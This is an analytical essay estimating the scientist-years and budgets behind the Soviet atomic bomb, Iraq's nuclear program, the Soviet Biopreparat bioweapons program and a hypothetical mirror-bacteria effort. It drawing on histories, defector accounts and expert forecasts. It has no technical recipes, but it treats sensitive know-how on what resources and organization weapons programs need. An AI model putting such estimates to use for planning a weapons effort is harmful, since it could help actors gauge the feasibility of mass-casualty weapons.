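The estimate for the Manhattan Project was about 3,000, with a range of 1,500 to 6,000. On these figures, the Soviet Union saved no research labor by coming second. The Soviet count is weak evidence, though, because by 1950 some of the researchers were working on improved bombs and on the hydrogen bomb, and the Americans who made the estimate could see very little of the Soviet program. According to the CIA, its analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and they repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Even if the true Soviet figure were half as large, it would still be hundreds of times the research labor Livermore used on a design.

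Much of the production labor was forced. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* counts 2,295 prisoners at the new uranium combine in Central Asia by August 1945, among them geologists, chemists and mechanics whom the security police had picked from other camps. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* cites CIA documents reporting about 60,000 convicts at the main plutonium site, though the year is unclear.

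Cost is harder still to establish. Артёмов found that the leaders ran the project from one decision to the next, without a general plan and without calculating the total resources they would need. The government issued more than a thousand decrees about it between September 1945 and August 1949. In 1948 the project took over a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk for a uranium metal plant, without first telling the ministry that had already spent 60 million rubles on it. The government planned to invest 20 billion rubles in the industry from 1950 to 1954, then raised this to 27 billion, and eventually spent more. It didn't calculate the running costs. Converting these sums into dollars would mean little in any case, because the state set the prices and prisoners did part of the work.

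### What espionage supplied

Soviet agents passed on a great deal of information about the American bomb. According to PIR Center's *Интервью с А.К. Чернышевым* (2023), an interview published by a Moscow research institute, the bomb's physical scheme came from abroad, but the Soviet Union had to create the technology and production itself. Soviet engineers built the country's first reactor and the plutonium plant, and developed the metalworking that followed.

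Shamberg credits the bomb to Soviet scientists and engineers and rejects some popular accounts that credit it to the spies, but still calls the intelligence very valuable. Holloway judges that espionage saved the project one or two years, so without it the first test might have come in 1950 or 1951. The Soviet Union also recruited German specialists after the war, but Artemov and Vodichev report that their contribution was minimal.

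The dates of the main steps suggest that the Soviet Union took four years, even with a design in hand, because for most of that time it had no fissile material to put in a bomb. The first experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, sixteen months after the Special Committee began work. The production reactor followed in the middle of 1948, and plutonium metal was ready in the middle of 1949, only weeks before the test on 29 August. Holloway stresses that finding enough uranium was the main difficulty in the early years, since the country had few known deposits. In April 1949 the authorities accused the Ministry of Geology of "political and organizational errors" for failing to find rich ones.

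The American program took about three years from the creation of the Manhattan Project to the Trinity test. The Soviet Union took a year longer, even though it knew the bomb worked and had a description of it, because it had a smaller industrial base and the war had devastated the country. The American example mainly gave it confidence. Goncharov and Ryabev's *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (2001) traces Soviet ideas about the bomb back to 1939, so the physics had been available for years before the government was willing to pay for the plants.

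### Iraq, 1981 to 1991

Iraq's program began with some apparent advantages over the Soviet one. By then five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons, and researchers had been publishing work on nuclear physics and reactor engineering for more than thirty years. Iraq also had oil money and access to foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it bought a research reactor, usually called Osirak, from France, but Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it started up.

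Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. It put much of its effort into the electromagnetic method, which a wartime plant at Oak Ridge had used and other countries had long since abandoned as inefficient. In 1987 a second group, under Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, began work on centrifuges with help from foreign engineers. Another team worked on the weapon itself. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The war of January 1991 ended all this work.

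Most of what is known comes from the inspectors who followed. The United Nations Security Council assigned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programs, to find and dismantle what was left. In September 1991 its team found documents about the weapons work, and Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them taking the papers away. Iraq handed over many more documents after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. In its summary report of October 1997, the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had itself produced more than a few grams of weapons-grade material or had made a weapon.

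Figures for staff and spending are much less reliable. The best-known come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who left the country in the 1990s. He said the program had 400 scientists and technicians and had cost $400 million by the time of the Israeli attack, and later grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of what he said about his role and the program. If his figures are roughly right and the staff grew steadily, Iraq used about 35,000 person-years between 1981 and 1991, a fifth of the labor estimated for the Manhattan Project. The spending would be very roughly half the Manhattan Project's cost, which was $20 billion in 1996 dollars.

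From this, Iraq got a few grams of material and an unfinished design. The program stopped while several of its plants were still under construction, so the result was not a plain failure. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Iraqi participants, concludes in *Unclear Physics* (2016) that Iraq almost succeeded. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted attempt to restart it. The group judged that Iraq's ability to rebuild the program had decayed steadily between 1991 and 2003. The surviving participants still knew that a bomb would work, and many knew a good deal about how, but the teams and equipment were gone.

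### Why later programs ran slower

Iraq fits a wider pattern. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and a *Foreign Affairs* article the same year, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compares nuclear weapons programs that states began before and after 1970. Successful programs took about seven years on average in the earlier period and about seventeen in the later one, when most states that tried failed. If knowledge were the main obstacle, the later programs should have been faster, since the information available to newcomers grew every year.

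Hymans's explanation is management. A bomb requires thousands of specialists to cooperate for years on problems that their political leaders don't understand. In states with professional institutions, leaders tend to set the goal and leave scientists to organize the work. Many of the later programs belonged to dictators in states with weak institutions, who interfered, set impossible deadlines, rewarded flattery and punished honest reports of failure. Scientists responded by hiding problems or doing the minimum. In Iraq, one of his main examples, the regime arrested its most capable nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1980 after he protested a colleague's arrest, then released him the following year to lead the enrichment work. Hussein Kamel later ran his part of the program through threats.

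The Soviet project fits Hymans's view better than its reputation for harshness suggests. Artemov describes how Beria's officials treated late or faulty deliveries as sabotage, and how the managers of one factory went on trial over a valve for a vacuum pump. But Artemov and Vodichev, drawing on a study of the project's personnel files, report that it recruited scientists mostly with their consent. Its managers often did not punish people who evaded mobilization, because they thought volunteers worked harder. They also hired people they needed even when the security services distrusted them for their ethnicity, relatives or criminal records. At the center of the project, competence usually counted for more than loyalty. Fear fell mainly on the ministries and suppliers, where it may have done less damage than it would have among people who had to report experimental results.

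Tighter export controls are one rival explanation for the slowdown. Supplier countries restricted nuclear exports further after India tested a device in 1974, so later programs had to make or smuggle equipment that earlier ones could sometimes buy. The controls didn't stop Iraq from buying a great deal from European firms in the 1980s, but they forced its engineers to work through front companies and make do with parts that didn't match.

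Sabotage and war also affected Iraq's program. In 1979 saboteurs, widely assumed to be Israeli agents, blew up parts of the Osirak reactor in a French warehouse before delivery. The 1981 air raid on the reactor removed one possible source of plutonium, but its overall effect is disputed. Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it also turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. The 1991 war was decisive, but Iraq had then been working in earnest for less than ten years, well short of Hymans's seventeen-year average for later programs that succeeded. Nobody can say whether bad management would eventually have stopped the program without the war.

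The two groups of states also differ in more than their management. The early programs belonged mainly to industrial powers, several of which had taken part in the wartime research or followed it closely. Many of the rich countries that could have built a bomb after 1970 had chosen not to, and most of the states that tried had less industry and fewer engineers than the early ones. Some of the slowdown would therefore have occurred even with perfect management. Hymans is persuasive that management matters, but his case that it explains most of the ten-year difference is weaker, especially since the averages come from so few programs.

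The argument implies that two programs can get very different results from the same number of scientist-years. If Hamza's figures are even half right, Iraq had a research staff comparable to that of Los Alamos and several times as long to work.

### The price of not knowing

If a later program could skip all the work done at Los Alamos, the savings would be a rough upper limit on how much of the Manhattan Project's research it could avoid by copying the design. By the headcount method, Los Alamos used 700 to 1,250 of the project's 1,600 to 4,500 scientist-years, or between 28 and 44 percent. Including the industrial engineers, at 2 percent of the project's total labor, would lower that share to about 15 percent. No real program could save this much, because a copied design still needs parts, measurements and a test. The Soviet Union, for example, set up a design bureau to reproduce bombs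 even though it already had descriptions of them.

Later programs could also skip some of the research done at other laboratories. After 1945, a new program could read that more than one American method of enriching uranium had worked, so it did not have to fund them all as a precaution. But it still had to learn how to build and run the plants, and the Soviet and Iraqi programs repeated this research at length. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a half of the American research went on questions that later programs could skip. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range. The Soviet figures are even consistent with no reduction in research, while the Livermore experiment shows a very large reduction for the single task of producing a design on paper.

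Proof that the bomb worked influenced governments' decisions more than it changed the work needed to build one. The Soviet government had good physicists and early intelligence reports before Hiroshima, but it committed hundreds of thousands of people only afterwards.

A program to develop a novel weapon has neither advantage. Артёмов describes the hydrogen bomb, which Soviet scientists developed independently, as more a scientific problem than an engineering one, unlike the atomic bomb. The project had to bring in additional scientists to solve it. For a weapon that nobody has built, the Manhattan Project is therefore a better guide to research labor than the programs that copied it.

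Not knowing whether a weapon can be built also affects when people give up. In the autumn of 1965, the Livermore designers thought they were a month or two from a final design, but they needed another year. They later wrote that they would have submitted their earlier version if they had known how long the rest would take. Still, they knew that the problem had a solution. A team that spent the same year on a weapon nobody had made could not have known whether it would ever succeed.

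## Biopreparat and the Soviet biological weapons program

In the early 1970s the Soviet government began trying to make new weapons by altering the genes of microbes that cause disease. The Soviet bomb of 1949 and Iraq's program, by contrast, were attempts to repeat a known weapon. Of the large state programs, the Soviet biological program comes closest to research on a novel biological weapon. It employed many more scientists than the Manhattan Project, but its records are far worse, so estimating the number of scientists takes more guesswork.

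### Two generations of weapons

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) divides the program into two generations. The first began in 1928, when a secret decree ordered work on offensive and defensive biological warfare. Its scientists used pathogens (disease-causing microbes) found in nature and could improve them only with traditional microbiology techniques.

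During the program's first generation, Stalin's purges of the late 1930s removed many able microbiologists, including the program's founder, Yakov Fishman. The security police also arrested scientists to get their expertise cheaply, and made some work in their own fields as prisoners. During the Second World War, the program shifted its emphasis to vaccines and other defenses. Offensive work grew again after 1945, partly because Soviet troops had captured staff of Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological weapons unit, and learned how large its program had been.

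By the late 1960s, progress had almost stopped. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later held a senior post in the program and wrote a memoir about it, claimed that the military command had considered closing the program. Most senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. After forty years, the program had turned nine natural pathogens and toxins into weapons, according to Zilinskas's list.

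### The decision to use genetic engineering

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program. Between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet government decided to expand its own. Zilinskas credits two men with the decision. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a prominent biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's top political body, on science. General Yefim Smirnov had run the military's biological work since the 1950s.

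Ovchinnikov wanted the Soviet Union to adopt genetic engineering, a technique American researchers were just developing for joining DNA from different organisms. He feared Soviet biology would fall even further behind the West, and he believed the leadership would fund the research only if it promised weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse money for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists he and his co-author interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the decision.

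The atomic bomb served as a model for the biological weapons program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the program, said that Ovchinnikov wrote a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov supposedly based it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons in secret cities. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends. The date he gave for the letter is also doubtful, because chemists discovered fission only at the end of that year.

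Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon's announcement. The security services told weapons scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its program, a belief the American government had helped to create. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a hidden biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake."

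Zilinskas writes that a top-secret order of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and called for a new organization, Biopreparat, to carry out much of the work. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, agrees that a decree of 1971 started the program but dates Biopreparat's creation to a second decree in 1973. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The program continued in violation of the treaty until Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ordered it to end in April 1992.

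### Biopreparat among the ministries

Biopreparat looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. By 1990 it had about 38 facilities, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Some of its institutes did develop and make medicines, which gave the weapons work a cover story and let Biopreparat deal with Western scientists without arousing much suspicion.

The military kept control of the whole program through the 15th Directorate, a department of the Ministry of Defense. Smithson reports that the directorate paid for Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. The ministry also had about a dozen installations where it did research, tested weapons in the open air and held the stockpile. Biopreparat did much of the new genetic research and kept factories ready to produce weapons if war came.

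Other parts of the government had smaller roles. The Ministry of Agriculture developed weapons against crops and livestock, and Ministry of Health institutes looked for useful pathogens. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did research for the program, and a secret council of officials and scientists advised on the biology. The KGB, the security service, had a small project on poisons for assassinations. A count of Biopreparat's staff therefore leaves out a large part of the program, but it also includes people who spent their careers making ordinary drugs.

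### Where the information comes from

Historians of the Soviet program have nothing like the Manhattan Project's staff and budget records. Zilinskas writes that all the official documents on the offensive work remain classified. The officers who ran the program have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Russia acknowledged the program in 1992, but since Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999 it has maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Russian law also makes it a crime to reveal information about the program.

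Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir. Domaradskij stayed in Russia and published a memoir there. Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent about a decade on their roughly 900-page history of the program and interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists. They warn of "large gaps" in what they found and could not establish whom the Soviet leaders planned to use the weapons against.

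These witnesses knew only part of the program. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions, and they learned much of what they knew from casual conversation with military colleagues. The witnesses' motives may also have biased their accounts. Defectors were more valuable to their new hosts if the program they had left was large and dangerous, while scientists who stayed in Russia had reason to play down their own part in it.

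Some physical evidence supports the general picture. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Western scientists who investigated in 1992 traced the outbreak to the plant. British and American experts visited seven other sites between 1991 and 1994, and found test chambers and safety equipment that made no sense for the civilian work their hosts described. Smithson has visited 16 former weapons facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists. The visits confirm that the program was large and offensive, but they can't show how many researchers it employed in a given year.

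### Staff and spending

The most detailed staff figures come from Alibek. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in biological and chemical weapons, reported them in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). NTI and Smithson give similar numbers.

| Organization | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | about 40,000, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers | Tucker |
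| Biopreparat | 30,000 to 40,000, including about 9,000 "key" scientists and engineers | NTI |
| Biopreparat, weapons program only | about 30,000 | Smithson |
| Ministry of Defense | about 15,000 | all three |
| Ministry of Agriculture | about 10,000 | all three |
| Academy of Sciences | hundreds of scientists | Tucker |
| Whole program | about 65,000 | NTI, Smithson |
| Whole program | about 70,000 | Tucker |

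The three counts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Smithson cites both Alibek's memoir and Tucker's article, and NTI cites an earlier report by Smithson. An error in Alibek's account would make most of the table wrong as well.

Some sources also repeat the figures imprecisely. In *Assessing the Trajectory of Biological Research and Development in the Russian Federation*, Gronvall and Attal-Juncqua (2023) write that Biopreparat employed "tens of thousands of scientists and engineers" at hundreds of facilities. Tens of thousands matches its total staff, but Alibek counted only about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Similarly, Tucker and NTI describe all of the Ministry of Agriculture's 10,000 people as scientists, while Smithson calls them staff. Smithson's wording is more plausible, because fewer than a quarter of the people at Biopreparat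 were scientists or engineers.

Even less is known about spending. NTI puts it at 100 to 200 million rubles a year at the program's height. Smithson reports that in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for new weapons and two new production plants. At the official exchange rate of about 0.6 rubles to the dollar, that is 120 million rubles a year, within NTI's range. But the Soviet government set that rate, and the plan may not have covered all of the program's spending.

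### Estimating the research labor

The staff figures are for the late 1980s, when the program was at its peak. Converting them to scientist-years requires assumptions about how many of the staff did research and how quickly the staff grew.

- Biopreparat's scientists and engineers: 9,000, or 6,750 if only three quarters worked on weapons, in line with Smithson's 30,000 out of 40,000.
- Scientists and engineers in the two ministries, at the same share of staff as in Biopreparat (22.5 percent): 25,000 × 22.5% ≈ 5,600.
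- Total at the peak: about 12,400 to 14,600.
- Those doing research, if between half and all of them did, and the rest designed and ran plants: 6,200 to 14,600.
- Average from 1973 to 1992, if it was between half and two thirds of the peak: 3,100 to 9,700.
- Multiplied by 19 years: about 59,000 to 185,000 scientist-years.

Biopreparat alone would account for 32,000 to 114,000 of these. The total leaves out the first generation, the Academy's scientists and the Ministry of Health because there are no usable numbers for them.

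The budget implies a smaller effort than the staff count does. In the mid-1980s the average Soviet wage was about 200 rubles a month, or 2,400 a year. At that rate, 65,000 people would have cost 156 million rubles in wages. That is most of the largest budget NTI reports and more than the smallest, so little or nothing would have been left for buildings, equipment and materials. Either the budget figures omit some costs, or many of the 65,000 people spent much of their time on something other than weapons.

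- Budget: 150 million rubles a year, the middle of NTI's range.
- Wages, if they took half of this: 75 million rubles.
- Divided by 2,400 rubles: about 31,000 people, or 48 percent of 65,000.
- Scientist-years, if they fall in proportion: about 28,000 to 89,000.

Together, the two methods give a range of roughly 30,000 to 185,000 scientist-years. The Manhattan Project used about 3,000, so the Soviet program used between 10 and 60 times as much research labor, even though its peak staff was only about half as large. Research was a much larger part of the work than it was for the atomic bomb. The second method also relies on the proportions in Alibek's figures, so it would not correct an error in his count of scientists.

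A range this wide gives little indication of how much labor any one weapon required. The program evaluated about fifty pathogens and toxins for military use, according to NTI. Dividing the total evenly among them would give 600 to 3,700 scientist-years each, but the program did not divide its work evenly. Some scientists developed vaccines or improved manufacturing, and others worked on candidates that the military rejected. No published source gives the number of people who worked on a single project from beginning to end.

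### What the program achieved

The leaders of the second generation wanted pathogens better suited to war than those found in nature, and the ability to produce them in quantity at short notice. They also wanted, eventually, entirely new kinds of biological weapon.

Biopreparat and the military built several plants capable of large-scale production. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American teams visited some of them and saw the equipment. How much the plants made is disputed. Smithson reports that the CIA and the American defense department thought Alibek had exaggerated the quantities the Soviet Union could or did produce, but she replies that the visits revealed astonishing capacity. The visits are better evidence of what a plant could have made in a war than of what it made each year in peacetime.

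The scientists also altered known pathogens, making some resistant to several standard drugs, and according to Smithson some of the altered pathogens became finished weapons. More ambitious projects combined genetic material from different organisms. A few of these combinations worked in laboratory animals, but when the Soviet economy collapsed in 1991, budget cuts stopped the work before any reached production.

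Zilinskas lists 15 pathogens that the second generation turned into weapons, four of them for use against animals. Of the 11 for use against people, seven were already on the first generation's list, and the other four also occur in nature. The list gives only species, so it doesn't show how much the scientists had changed each one. Even so, the program's usable weapons after twenty years were mostly improved versions of those it started with.

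Historians and Alibek disagree most clearly about missiles. Smithson, drawing on Alibek and others, describes a 1988 decision to assign biological weapons to a large intercontinental missile with multiple warheads. FAS reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that no biological weapons system for that missile was ever completed or tested. Alibek may have been describing a plan that officials approved but engineers never carried out. Outside experts have also challenged his claim that the Red Army used a biological weapon against German troops in 1942.

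Russia gave the least flattering account in its 1992 declaration to other treaty members, where it said that the program had never achieved anything of military significance because its methods, equipment and materials were poor. The government had an obvious interest in saying so, and the declaration did not mention Biopreparat. Smithson takes nearly the opposite view and rates the program's science as "advanced, cutting-edge." She cites Western scientists who visited the laboratories and were impressed by how much their Soviet colleagues had done without the best equipment.

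These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the program could produce original science without producing many new weapons. Carl Shulman was right in the interview cited earlier that a very large workforce delivered few new weapons, but the laboratory results suggest that by the 1980s the program's scientists could do more than he implies.

### The damage from Lysenko

One explanation for the modest results is the state of Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and won the support of Stalin and then of Khrushchev. Until 1964, Soviet biologists could not openly teach or practice the standard theory of inheritance. A few kept working under false pretenses in institutes of physics and chemistry, and one leading center of molecular genetics grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy. But Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists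 did not understand molecular biology, much less how to apply it.

This probably explains much of the slow start. The government could build institutes in a few years, but it also had to train people in a science that their professors had never learned. Tucker reports that altering the genes of known pathogens became the top priority for Biopreparat's institutes in 1984, more than ten years after the program began.

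Lysenko's influence explains less about the later years, when the program could recruit from the best universities and its scientists were doing original work. Genetic engineering was also new everywhere. American researchers had published the first experiments only in 1972 and 1973, so even a country with excellent biology would have spent years learning what the technique could do. Hiring more scientists could not quickly make up for missing basic science, as in Levin and Maas's example of nuclear physics in 1932.

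### Secrecy inside the program

Biopreparat's scientists worked under several levels of secrecy. Smithson describes how most recruits accepted what looked like an ordinary research job. At the second level, officials told them the work was for defense against American weapons. They did not learn it was offensive until the third level, or hear about particular weapons and how some of the projects fitted together until the fourth. Managers told new scientists not to talk to people in neighboring laboratories, and few ever knew everything their own institute was doing.

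Such rules slow research because scientists can't learn from each other's mistakes or find out that a colleague has already solved their problem. Los Alamos, by contrast, allowed its scientists to discuss their work fairly freely within the laboratory. Richard Feynman's computing group sped up greatly after its operators learned what their calculations were for. Many people in Biopreparat were never told what their work was for.

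The barriers also ran between organizations, even though the military institute in Sverdlovsk and Biopreparat belonged to the same program under the same directorate. Tucker retells a story from Domaradskij's memoir about a scientist named Anisimov, who had developed a modified strain of a pathogen at the Sverdlovsk institute. After moving to a Biopreparat facility, he wanted to use the strain for his doctorate, so he stole a sample. Tests proved where the sample had come from, but senior officials reportedly covered up the theft.

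It is impossible to say how much time the program lost to secrecy. Secrecy also helped the research in some ways, since Biopreparat's civilian cover gave the program access to foreign science that an openly military institute would have struggled more to get.

### Targets and fear

Soviet economic plans set production targets that workers often knew to be unrealistic, and many managers falsified their records to appear to meet them. Smithson describes this as a habit of the whole economy. If it extended to biological weapons, managers would have had a reason to prefer projects likely to produce countable results, and to report success prematurely. It would also make the evidence less reliable, because a senior official like Alibek learned about many projects from reports that his subordinates had written to please him.

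Fear may have had a similar effect. The KGB watched the staff constantly, and many who objected to the work believed they would face severe consequences if they left. The program also rewarded its best scientists with good pay, holidays and access to special shops, so fear was not their only reason to work hard.

This explanation isn't sufficient by itself, because the Soviet atomic project had the same planned economy and a more dangerous police chief, yet tested a bomb within four years. But that project had a clear goal and a public test of success, which was whether the bomb exploded. Nobody could test a biological weapon as conclusively without using it on people. False or optimistic reports could therefore go undetected for longer, and officials had less reliable information about which projects deserved more money.

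### Organization

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former weapons scientists from both the Soviet and American programs, treats organization as the central problem. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that a program can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail, because the outcome depends on less tangible factors, including whether people can pass on practical skill. In her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she concludes that such programs rarely achieve the results their governments expect, however much they spend.

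She divides the causes into two groups, according to a discussion of the book by ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security. One group covers conditions inside a program, such as its structure and how managers organize daily work, and the other covers the political and organizational setting around it. In this account, secrecy and political interference do harm by separating people who need to work together and breaking up teams that have learned to do something difficult.

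After the Sverdlovsk accident, the Soviet government moved production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The new plant had written instructions and help from experienced staff, but it still needed several years to repeat what the older plant could do. If the program had this much trouble moving a known process between two of its own sites, it must have lost a great deal of labor to similar problems in research, where there were no instructions to follow.

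Her account resembles Hymans's explanation for the slow nuclear programs after 1970, and it has a similar weakness. Lysenko, secrecy and fear all affect how people work together, so an explanation based on organization can include them all, and it is hard to imagine a failure it would not explain. It does make one useful prediction, that adding scientists to a badly organized program will bring little improvement. The Soviet Union came close to testing this when it added tens of thousands of staff after 1973, but it changed the science at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

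Making weapons was only part of what the program's scientists were trying to do, although all these explanations assume it was their main aim. Several people who knew Ovchinnikov told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in biological warfare and used it to gain power and to fund the scientists he favored. Biopreparat also made medicines, and the wider program did a lot of defensive research. If a third of the scientist-years went to purposes other than weapons, the weapons work was smaller than the payroll suggests and its results look less disappointing.

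### The American program as a comparison

The United States ran its own biological weapons program from 1943 to 1969, and its size is better documented because the Army gave Congress an official history in 1977. The program employed about 3,900 people at its wartime peak, most of them in the military, and spent about $60 million during the war, around 3 percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Its total spending is usually estimated at about $700 million. If half of that paid for research, and each scientist cost $30,000 to $60,000 a year including equipment and support staff, the program used roughly 6,000 to 12,000 scientist-years. It had seven agents ready for military use when Nixon ended it, compared with 11 for the second Soviet generation, which probably used several times as much research labor. The American program was legal at the time and could hire and organize its scientists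 more normally, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But it used only natural pathogens and toxins, which is much easier than redesigning them. The Soviet program also saved some work by copying. According to FAS, American documents declassified in the 1970s appear to have helped Soviet engineers, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design.

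## Mirror bacteria: estimating the effort before anyone has built them

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so there are no payroll or budget records to show how much research it would take. Any estimate is a forecast, and most of the available forecasts come from one group of scientists, some of whom once hoped to build the organism themselves.

### What the scientists warned about

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. Such a bacterium could only come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once.

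The main warning was *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December and supported by a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included people who had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. Many researchers who discussed the idea at a National Science Foundation meeting in 2019 had turned against it by 2024, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* in MIT Technology Review.

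Adamala and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium might multiply inside people, animals and plants with little resistance, because immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Outdoors, it might also escape the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

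Mirror bacteria would make a poor weapon for anyone who wanted to survive their use. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think some actors might pursue them anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they could control the result (*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND research institute, 2026).

The danger is a prediction, and parts of it are open to doubt. The American immunologists' association, AAI (2025), notes that some immune defenses depend less on handedness and might still respond. It is also uncertain whether the cells that normally swallow and kill bacteria could deal with mirror ones. The Kazakh news site KZ24 reports that British government science advisers have pointed out that mirrored molecules could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Detailed skepticism is rare, though. The blog post *The Inverted Bacteria That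 Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* describes a hard search for it, which found the fullest case in a piece by David Manheim, who began as a skeptic but ended up raising his own estimate of the risk to around ten percent.

### Time and money

In the *Science* article, Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least ten years away and would need large investments and major technical advances. They named no sum. Slides that the group presented in April 2025, National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), give two cases:

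- 15 to 30 years if research continues as usual.
- More than 10 years with a dedicated effort costing $500 million to $1 billion.

The slides call both timelines "highly uncertain". Later accounts blur the two cases. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a single estimate of ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, write that the work may take more than ten years, but that spending $500 million to $1 billion might speed it up. Taken literally, this means a well-funded program could finish in under ten years, a claim that isn't in the slides. Relman is one of the 38 authors, so the difference is probably due to loose wording rather than a different estimate.

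The estimates rest on the authors' analysis of the technical barriers and of how quickly progress in neighboring fields might lower them. Several authors work in those fields, so they know the state of the art as well as anyone. But neither the article nor the slides divide the money between staff, equipment and materials. The slides compare the effort to the Human Genome Project, the international program that read the sequence of human DNA. That project cost about $6 billion in today's money, at least six times the estimate for mirror bacteria, so the comparison must concern the type of effort and not its cost. The technical report describes a substantial number of skilled scientists working together for many years, with a large budget and unrestricted access to specialized suppliers.

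A rough conversion gives the research labor:

- Budget: $500 million to $1 billion.
- Cost of one researcher for a year, including equipment and materials: $200,000 to $400,000, an assumption based on typical American laboratory costs.
- Research labor: 1,250 to 5,000 scientist-years.
- Spread over ten years: 125 to 500 researchers at a time.

This estimate is close to the one of 3,000 scientist-years for the Manhattan Project. Like that one, it probably leaves out research in neighboring fields that the effort would draw on. Expensive materials could take up much of the budget, which would lower the number of scientists.

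Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* mentions a $3 million National Science Foundation grant in 2019 to researchers then leading the work on mirror life, which is 0.6 percent of the lower of the two budgets. Even with more than a hundred times as much money as that grant, the forecasters expect the work to take over ten years. They seem to think that much of it has to happen in sequence, however many people a program hires.

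### A determined state, or a breakthrough

None of these forecasts treats a state program separately. The dedicated effort comes closest, but its budget is small for a government. The five-year plan for biological weapons that Gorbachev approved in 1987 cost about as much as that effort would. A state could spend ten times more, and the forecasts don't indicate how many years that would save. The answer depends on how readily the work divides, which Levin and Maas call the problem's "surface area".

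For smaller groups, the effort needed depends on what other scientists publish. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, by a RAND physical scientist in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe could not create mirror organisms unless legitimate organizations had first done the preparatory work. The technical report uses similar reasoning to justify publishing its warning. It judges that malicious groups could do little with the warning in the near term, while well-meaning scientists unaware of the danger might do most of the work for them. If so, the work left for a group that starts later could shrink every year, even if nobody sets out to make a weapon.

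The forecasts give no probability for a breakthrough. Adamala and colleagues recommend reviewing controls regularly because scientific progress may open other ways of creating mirror life. Kalra and colleagues add that there are few reliable early warning signs, so a government might not notice if the expected time fell from ten years to three.

### What has changed since the warning

Estimates of when mirror life could be created have barely changed since the original article. In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues cited experts who thought it could become a reality within the next few decades. KZ24 reports that the World Health Organization puts it at least about a decade away, and the Ukrainian news site PSM7 attributes the same minimum to the UN's scientific advisory board. Ten years from the original article is December 2034, which is now little more than eight years away, but the reported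 minimum is still a decade. These bodies may believe that progress has been slow, but they are more likely to be repeating the first estimate, so their agreement adds little evidence.

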